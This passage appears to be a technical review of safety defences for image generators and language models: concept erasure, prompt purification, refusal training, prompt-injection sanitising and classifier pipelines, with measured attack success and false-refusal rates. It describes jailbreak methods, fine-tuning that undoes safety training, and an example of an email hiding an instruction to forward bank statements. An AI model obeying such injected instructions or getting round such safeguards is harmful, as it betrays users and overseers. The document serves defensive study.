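The main encoder can't explain all the differences, since Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage share one, yet SAFREE was more than twice as effective on Qwen-Image. HunyuanImage has a second encoder, ByT5, which could still pass harmful wording to the generator if a purifier changes only the first encoder's output. HunyuanImage also produced explicit pictures more readily than the other generators without a defence, so its prompts may have needed a stronger correction.

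InternVL-U combines image generation with understanding and reasoning in a single multimodal model. SAFREE made only 29.2% of the model's unsafe pictures safe, compared with 54.1% for SAGE. Unlike SAFREE, SAGE accounts for context by encoding the prompt again for each word it tests. This takes much more computation with an encoder of several billion parameters than with the far smaller CLIP encoder. A language-model encoder may also surround the prompt with system instructions and formatting tokens, which SAGE leaves unchanged.

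The complete InGuard system reached a safety rate of 97.9% to 98.8%, counting every refused request as safe. SAGE alone corrected only 30% to 68% of the unsafe pictures it was given, so much of the protection must come from refusals and from the check during generation.

Old attack prompts are a poor test of defences on newer generators. Without any defence, the MMA-Diffusion prompts produced explicit pictures 95.7% of the time in Yoon and colleagues' test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only 1.24% of the time in Alibaba's test on FLUX.2 [klein]. Even an ineffective defence would therefore score well on FLUX.2 [klein] with these prompts. Alibaba's own prompts, which a vision-language model wrote from real images, produced explicit pictures 30.5% of the time on the same generator.

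### Concept erasure on FLUX and Open-Sora

UCE and ESD-x were designed to change cross-attention layers, but FLUX has no separate ones because its text and image tokens pass through the same attention mechanism. Fan and colleagues tried zeroing the attention to an unwanted word. This removed the concept when the prompt spelled the word correctly, but a misspelling could bring it back, much as it can get past a word blacklist.

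EraseAnything++ introduces a method that trains a small adapter on FLUX, using a version of ESD's loss adapted to flow matching and penalising attention to the unwanted word. The paper treats T5 as unreliable for identifying related words, so a language model suggests harmless concepts to preserve. The paper also adapts older methods to FLUX.1 [dev], which has 12 billion parameters, and counts exposed body parts in pictures generated from the I2P prompts.

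| Method on FLUX.1 [dev] | All detections | Without armpits, bellies and feet | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 605 | 228 | 21.3 | 30.9 |
| ESD-x | 506 | 199 | 23.1 | 28.4 |
| ESD-u | 312 | 107 | 22.5 | 28.1 |
| MACE | 256 | 112 | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| UCE | 173 | 58 | 30.7 | 24.6 |
| EraseAnything++ | 182 | 58 | 21.7 | 30.4 |

ESD-u and MACE each removed 88% of detections in the PromptSan experiments on Stable Diffusion, but only 48% and 58% in these tests on FLUX. UCE removed 71%, but it made pictures match their captions much less well. EraseAnything++ was about as effective as UCE and did far less damage, which suggests that erasure can work on FLUX if developers adapt the method to the architecture.

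Resistance to attack was weaker. Between 11% and 36% of Ring-A-Bell attacks succeeded against the erased models, but at least 85% of attacks from another benchmark, ReFlux, succeeded against every model tested with it. In Fan and colleagues' results, ESD-x had a lower attack success rate than EraseAnything++ on Ring-A-Bell, and MACE had a lower rate on ReFlux, although they write that EraseAnything++ had the lowest rate on every benchmark.

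Other methods change FLUX's behaviour in different places. *FlowErase-OPD* trains a separate expert for each unwanted concept, then combines the experts in one adapter. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) needs no training. It compares the directions from noise to image for an unwanted concept and a substitute, and uses the difference to adjust the generator's direction, so it doesn't require choosing which token embeddings to change.

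In *SafeRoPE*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) rotate some of the queries and keys in FLUX's attention heads, changing only the part of each vector that lies along directions typical of unwanted words. They trained these rotations on FLUX.1-dev and applied them unchanged to FLUX.1-schnell, a faster model with a similar design.

| Unwanted content on FLUX.1-schnell (lower is better) | No defence | Rotations from FLUX.1-dev | Rotations trained on schnell |
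|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, the team's own prompts | 41.9 | 23.6 | 14.6 |
| Nudity, I2P | 6.9 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Blood | 34.2 | 16.4 | 13.7 |
| Van Gogh's style | 41.1 | 39.7 | 24.6 |

The transferred rotations kept most of their effect on blood but almost none on Van Gogh's style. A defence may need new training for some concepts, even between closely related models.

Yang and colleagues also tried random rotations on FLUX.1-dev. These barely reduced nudity on the team's own prompts, from 38.8 to 35.2, but lowered the Van Gogh score from 76.7 to 24.6. That was lower than the scores for UCE (26.0) and ESD (30.1), and not far above the score for the trained rotations (19.2). A fairly arbitrary change can therefore produce a large reduction on a new generator. The tests of SAFREE and PurifyGen on other generators did not include random rotations or a similar control.

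Fan and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of purification and erasure outside Stable Diffusion, testing both on Open-Sora, a video generator that uses T5. They measured the share of frames with nudity and how reliably the model still drew harmless objects.

| Defence on Open-Sora | Nudity, detailed prompts | Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | Harmless objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 28.6% | 90.5 |
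| Negative prompt | 36.0% | 11.8% | 91.9 |
| SAFREE | 32.1% | 13.2% | 48.5 |
| T2VUnlearning | 19.7% | 7.0% | 87.0 |
| EraseAnything++ | 17.3% | 8.0% | 89.4 |

SAFREE roughly halved nudity, but the score for harmless objects also fell by almost half. SAFREE's relative threshold may be partly responsible, since it can flag the main noun of a harmless prompt. The two erasure methods, EraseAnything++ and T2VUnlearning, removed more nudity and lowered the harmless-object score much less. Fan and colleagues had a reason to favour EraseAnything++, but not T2VUnlearning, an earlier method from other researchers. But erasure isn't always so precise. When the target was a type of object, T2VUnlearning reduced recognition of other objects from 78.4% to 54.0%, about as much as SAFREE did.

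### Who can apply or remove a defence

A company that runs a generator on its own servers controls the weights, the embeddings and the denoising steps, so it can use any of these defences.

A business that buys access through a text interface has fewer options. It can refuse prompts that contain listed words, run its own classifier, have a language model reword requests and check the finished pictures. It can't edit the weights, and it can't use SAFREE, PurifyGen or SAGE, because all three replace embeddings between the text encoder and the denoising network. If the provider's purifier works badly for the business's customers, the business can only ask the provider to change it.

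Someone running open weights can leave out a purifier as easily as an add-on safety checker. SafeRoPE's rotations are also separate from the original weights.

Concept erasure can be harder to remove, depending on how the developer distributes it. Developers can merge an adapter, such as the one from EraseAnything++, into the model's weights, but if they release it as a separate file, users can choose not to load it. Users can also replace an edited CLIP encoder with the original, which is freely available. If the unedited generator is already public, as Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1 [dev] are, they can download that instead. Erasure therefore protects best when developers apply it before they first release the weights.

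## The same three defences in language models

A diffusion model can't refuse a request, so any refusal has to come from a filter around it. Developers can train a language model itself to refuse, because a refusal is text the model can generate like any other answer. Since the question and the answer are both text, a filter can check either one just as easily. A purifier can alter the question, but the result still has to make sense.

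### Word lists for prompts and training data

A keyword blacklist works the same way on chat messages as on image prompts and has the same blind spots. Some developers reduce these blind spots. For example, the guard for the video-generation system in *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) reduces each word to its dictionary form before searching the list, so one entry covers singular and plural. It also uses a language-model classifier to handle prompts with more complex meanings.

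A blacklisted word is weaker evidence of harm in a chat than in an image prompt. Someone who asks for a picture of a man being killed wants the picture to show a killing, but someone who types "kill" to a chatbot may be threatening a person, asking about weeds, translating a crime novel or trying to stop a frozen program.

Developers have also used word lists to clean training text, much as the makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed explicit images before training. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a collection of 365 million English web pages. Its creators had dropped every page that contained a word from a list first written to keep a search engine from suggesting rude completions. This removed 30 million pages, which made up 8% of the total but contained 21% of the text. The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as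 those that remained, as one would expect, since a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word.

Only 31% of a sample of removed pages fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. Dodge and colleagues also checked 50 removed pages that mentioned the words "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% and 36% of them, respectively, to be neither offensive nor sexual. An automatic classifier of dialects, which can make mistakes on individual pages, showed a large difference in removal rates:

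| Most likely dialect of the page | Share removed by the word list |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

Google trained the text encoder T5 on C4, and the pages missing from C4 may be one reason T5's embedding of "nude" has such unrelated neighbours.

Trained filters have not solved the problem. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared rule-based and classifier-based methods of cleaning training data, and all of them removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) found that both data filters and the guardrails that moderate chats flagged too many mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans. People who reviewed the flagged text would have kept 88.5% of what a data filter flagged and 91.3% of what a guardrail flagged.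 A user can see when a guardrail wrongly refuses a question and can rephrase it, but cannot see which pages a data filter removed before the model was trained.

### How developers train a model to refuse

Safety training usually starts with examples of good answers, including refusals, for the model to imitate. Preference training follows, in which the model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

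$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(r\,|\,x)}{\pi_0(r\,|\,x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(h\,|\,x)}{\pi_0(h\,|\,x)}\right),$$

where $x$ is a harmful request, $r$ a refusal, $h$ a harmful answer, $\pi_0$ the model before this stage and $\pi_\theta$ the model in training. The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, and $\beta$ controls how far the new model may drift from the old one. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful answer less likely.

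OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about a safety policy before answering. Developers write the policy and have a model produce example answers that reason through it. They then train the model on these examples without the policy text, so that it learns to recall the policy and apply it. In principle, this should help with requests unlike those in the training data, because the model can work out how a rule applies to a new case.

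Preference training has a weakness that is visible in its loss. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so

$$\pi_\theta(h\,|\,x) = \pi_\theta(h_1\,|\,x)\;\pi_\theta(h_{>1}\,|\,x,h_1).$$

If training pushes the first factor to nearly zero, the whole answer becomes very unlikely, even if the second factor stays close to 1. The model would then almost never begin a harmful answer, but would finish one if it did begin.

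### Safety training that covers only the first tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested whether this happens in practice. They took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer, and compared a safety-trained model with the same model before safety training. At each position $k$ in the harmful answer $y$, they measured how much the two models' predictions for the next token differed:

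$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{safe}}(v\,|\,x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{safe}}(v\,|\,x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\,|\,x,y_{<k})}.$$

The sum runs over every possible next token $v$, and $D_k$ is zero if the two models' predictions are identical. For both Llama-2 and Gemma, the difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

In a second experiment, Llama-2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues started its answers with a short apology and refusal, the figure fell to 2.1%. Models learn from ordinary text that a refusal is rarely followed by compliance, so safety training can prevent many harmful answers by changing only how an answer begins.

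Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. People who write example answers don't naturally write one that begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful beginning to learn from.

Their remedy is to write the missing examples. In each one, a harmful request is followed by the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$ and then by a refusal $r$. Half the time $k$ is zero, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The training loss is

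$$0.2\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(r\,|\,x,h_{\le k})\big] + 0.8\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\,|\,x')\big],$$

where the second term uses harmless requests $x'$ with the original model's own answers $y'$, to keep its other behaviour the same. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 on 256 such harmful examples.

| Test on Llama-2 | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Answer already contains 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
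| Answer already contains 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised adversarial text, first prompt set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised adversarial text, second prompt set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

After the training, the model's answers to harmless requests were slightly worse. A judge preferred them to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. Results improved most in the first two rows, but those tests closely resemble the new training examples. Nearly a fifth of attacks using optimised text, which the training did not include, still succeeded.

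Shallow training is also easy to undo. Six steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples raised Llama-2's ASR from 1.5% to 87.9%. Fine-tuning it to summarise conversations, a harmless task, raised the ASR to 23.4%, much as harmless fine-tuning brought back concepts that ESD had erased from image generators. Qi and colleagues designed a fine-tuning loss that strongly discourages changes to the first five tokens. This loss kept the ASR after the summarising task to 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. But it lowered Llama-2's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 41.7% to 37.4%. A company can impose this loss when customers fine-tune its models on its servers.

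Later work suggests that safety training can still be made deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard preference training with a version that proceeds in stages. On a measure of how strongly training suppressed harmful tokens at positions 20 to 100, the standard version averaged 3.3 across three models and the staged version averaged 9.0. The test answers came from the same source as the training data, so the effect may be weaker on other kinds of request.

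*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal activity can show signs of harm even when its output doesn't. The researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. A simple linear classifier separated harmful from harmless answers far more clearly at that marker than at the last word of the answer, and the separation grew as the answer got longer. A model with shallow safety training may therefore still contain signs of harm later in an answer, which a defence could use to stop it.

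### Paraphrasing and retokenising

The first purifiers for language models targeted attacks in which software attaches a string of optimised gibberish to a harmful request. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tried having ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before it reached the protected model. A paraphrase keeps the request but rarely reproduces the gibberish.

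| Protected model | ASR, attack | ASR, attack after paraphrasing | ASR, plain harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the attack's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It did little for Alpaca, which answered nearly every harmful request even without an attack. Paraphrasing removed the attack but left the harmful request intact, so it worked only if the model then refused. SAFREE and PurifyGen have to remove the harmful content itself, because an image generator would draw whatever they left in.

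Paraphrasing also made answers to harmless prompts worse, by about 10% for Vicuna and 15% for Guanaco. ChatGPT sometimes answered the question instead of rewording it. Vicuna then received the answer as its prompt and thanked the user for the information.

Retokenising is a milder change that splits some tokens into smaller pieces, so "studying" might become "study" and "ing". The text stays the same, but a string optimised for one sequence of tokens may stop working. With a moderate amount of splitting, the ASR fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but rose from 70% to 78% on Falcon. Splitting also made ordinary safety training less effective, as Vicuna complied with 11% of plain harmful requests instead of 6%, presumably because it had learned to refuse text split in the usual way.

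### Token Highlighter

Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Token Highlighter*, purify the embeddings instead of the text. Their method looks for the tokens that do most to make the model agree to a request:

1. The program computes how likely the model is to begin its answer with a fixed sentence of agreement, $y$.
2. For each token's embedding $x_i$, it calculates the size of the gradient, $\|\nabla_{x_i}\log P_\theta(y\,|\,x)\|$, which measures how much a small change to that token would affect the agreement.
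3. It selects the quarter of the tokens with the largest gradients.
4. It multiplies their embeddings by a factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and the model answers the altered prompt.

If "killed" had the embedding $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ from the earlier examples and $\beta$ were 0.3, the result would be $(0.24, 0.18, 0)$. SAFREE changes the direction of an embedding to remove harmful meaning, while Token Highlighter shortens the embedding and keeps its direction.

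It also tends to pick different words. In Hu and colleagues' examples, the tokens selected in optimised attacks all came from the added gibberish. In ordinary questions, harmful or not, they were mostly words and punctuation such as "How", "Please" and the question mark. The harmful subject often stays in place, so the model still has a harmful request to refuse, as it does after paraphrasing.

The table gives results for Vicuna, averaged over six kinds of attack. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to harmless questions over those of an older model.

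| Defence | ASR | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 77.2% |
| Token Highlighter, β = 0.3 | 14.2% | 69.8% |
| Token Highlighter, β = 0.4 | 46.3% | 75.1% |
| Token Highlighter, β = 0.5 | 59.7% | 77.2% |
| Shrinking random tokens | 55.0% | 74.3% |
| Gradient Cuff (a detector that refuses) | 40.8% | 73.8% |
| Semantic Smoothing (combines answers to reworded copies) | 13.2% | 30.1% |

At its best setting, Token Highlighter offers a good trade-off, and the comparison with random tokens shows that the choice of tokens matters. But raising $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.4 more than triples the ASR, and Hu and colleagues chose a different value for each model to balance the two scores. An operator with a new model would have to find a suitable value without knowing which attacks will come.

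Protection also varied by type of attack. At the best setting, the ASR was between 0% and 14% for four kinds of attack, but 27% and 38% for the two in which a language model rewrites the request in fluent prose. When Hu and colleagues adapted two of the attacks to the defence, the ASR on Vicuna rose by only 4 and 10 points. By contrast, researchers found in 2025 that many other published defences for language models failed against attackers who adapted to them.

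### When refusal is clearer

Removing harmful meaning is riskier with questions than with image prompts. Suppose a pet owner asks, "Which garden plants could kill my dog?" A purifier that removed "kill" would leave something like "Which garden plants could my dog...?", and the model might list plants that dogs like to eat. The owner would get a fluent answer to a different question, with no sign that the question had been changed.

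A purified picture can still be useful. A user who asks for a nude portrait and gets a clothed one can see the difference and may even be happy with the result. A text answer is useful only if it addresses the question, and people often ask because they can't judge the answer themselves. In one of Jain and colleagues' examples, heavy retokenising led Vicuna to answer a criminal request by saying it wasn't sure what the user was asking and inviting more context. The reply was harmless, but a refusal would have been clearer, and an innocent user whose prompt was garbled in the same way would have wasted time rephrasing it.

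*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) distinguishes "hard censorship", an explicit refusal, from "soft censorship", the omission of important elements from an answer. Purifying a question risks soft censorship. A refusal at least shows the user that a rule applied, and it can include a safer alternative or, in a conversation about self-harm, suggestions for where to find help.

### Removing instructions from what an agent reads

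Purification is better suited to text that the user didn't write. An attacker can hide instructions in the emails, web pages and documents that an AI agent reads during a task. The user's request is legitimate, so refusing it would only help the attacker disrupt the work.

CommandSans (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) removes instructions aimed at AI systems from text before an agent reads it. A small language model with 279 million parameters labels each token as part of such an instruction or not, and the program deletes the tokens marked as instructions. If an email asks its human reader to send a form by Friday, that request should stay intact, but a sentence in the same email that tells an AI assistant to forward bank statements should be deleted. The labelling model can't follow instructions itself, which makes it harder to hijack.

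For the basic version, GPT-4 labelled 4,000 ordinary examples of instructions and tool use, none of them attacks. An extended version also trained on synthetic documents with attacks inserted. AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office-style tasks, gave these results:

| Agent | ASR: none / basic / extended | Tasks completed without an attack: none / basic / extended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.7% / 5.8% / 3.5% | 67 / 72 / 75 |
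| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% / 1.2% / 0.7% | 86 / 82 / 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% / 2.5% / 0.8% | 77 / 66 / 72 |

Das and colleagues report no significant loss of usefulness, but two of the three agents completed fewer tasks with the defence, and Gemini completed 11 fewer with the basic version. GPT-4o completed up to eight more. Deleting text is unlikely to explain that gain, so differences of this size may be mostly chance. Any loss was far smaller than with a detector that stopped the agent whenever it suspected an attack. The detector let no attacks through, but the agents completed only seven to nine tasks.

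The choice of what to remove had a large effect on unfamiliar attacks. Das and colleagues trained a similar model to recognise only malicious instructions, rather than any instruction to an AI. On BIPIA, a benchmark with subtler attacks, it barely helped, lowering the ASR from 57.1% to 56.5%. The basic CommandSans lowered it to 13.8%. The extended version, which had extra training on attacks, lowered it only to 26.5%, but it did much better than the basic one on InjecAgent, a benchmark whose attacks use stock phrases (4.6% against 29.1%). Training on known attacks seems to help most with attacks of the same style.

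CommandSans can't remove harmful content that isn't an instruction. On BIPIA's programming questions, the basic version reduced the attack success rate only from 35.5% to 35.0%, because it deleted the instructions but left malicious code in place. Expert attackers who knew the system's design but not its weights succeeded in 2.8% of attempts. Retraining against some of these attacks lowered the rate to 1.7%, but that figure measures resistance to attacks that Das and colleagues had already seen.

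Its mistakes on ordinary documents are less well measured. In a test with inserted instructions, the cleaned text matched the original exactly in 82% of cases. *PARSE* (2026) suggests that the method might wrongly delete legal or financial wording such as "shall", but presents this as an untested hypothesis.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic handles the most dangerous requests with trained classifiers that can refuse a prompt or stop an answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which had one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

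Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that checking prompts and answers separately left gaps, since an answer may look harmless without the question. Their "exchange classifier" reads both together while the model is writing. It used 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers, so they put a check that needs less compute in front of it.

That check is a linear probe. It reads the model's internal activity $\psi_t$ at every layer after each token and computes

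$$p_t = \text{sigmoid}(w^{\top}\psi_t + b),$$

the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. The model has already computed $\psi_t$, so the probe costs almost nothing. To keep one odd token from triggering it, the system averages the scores over neighbouring tokens. If the result is high enough, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The two tend to make different mistakes, so they work better together than either does alone.

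Paid attackers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The table counts attacks that succeeded on more than five of the eight, with answers at least half as detailed as those of an unprotected model.

| System | Relative cost | Serious attacks found | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
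| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and clear, but the gain in safety is less certain because serious attacks were so rare. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious attacks on average, and if attempts were independent, there would be a 12% chance of one or none. The safety comparison is also uncertain because the systems protected different Claude models. Cunningham and colleagues add that experts outside the paid programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, found attacks on the third system that worked across the questions.

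The improvement in refusals also depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, but their own table lists 0.073% for a system of the same design, and from that baseline the reduction is only about a third. All these rates are far lower than the refusal rates of image services on OVERT's suspicious-looking prompts, but most real conversations with Claude have nothing to do with weapons. The probe was more likely than the separate classifiers to flag harmless scientific questions, so chemists and biologists probably get more wrongful refusals than average.

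OpenAI uses a similar sequence, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns a sensitive topic such as biology. If it does, a second classifier that uses more compute examines it. Both companies have focused this effort on a few extreme dangers, where a detailed answer could do great harm and few ordinary users have reason to ask.
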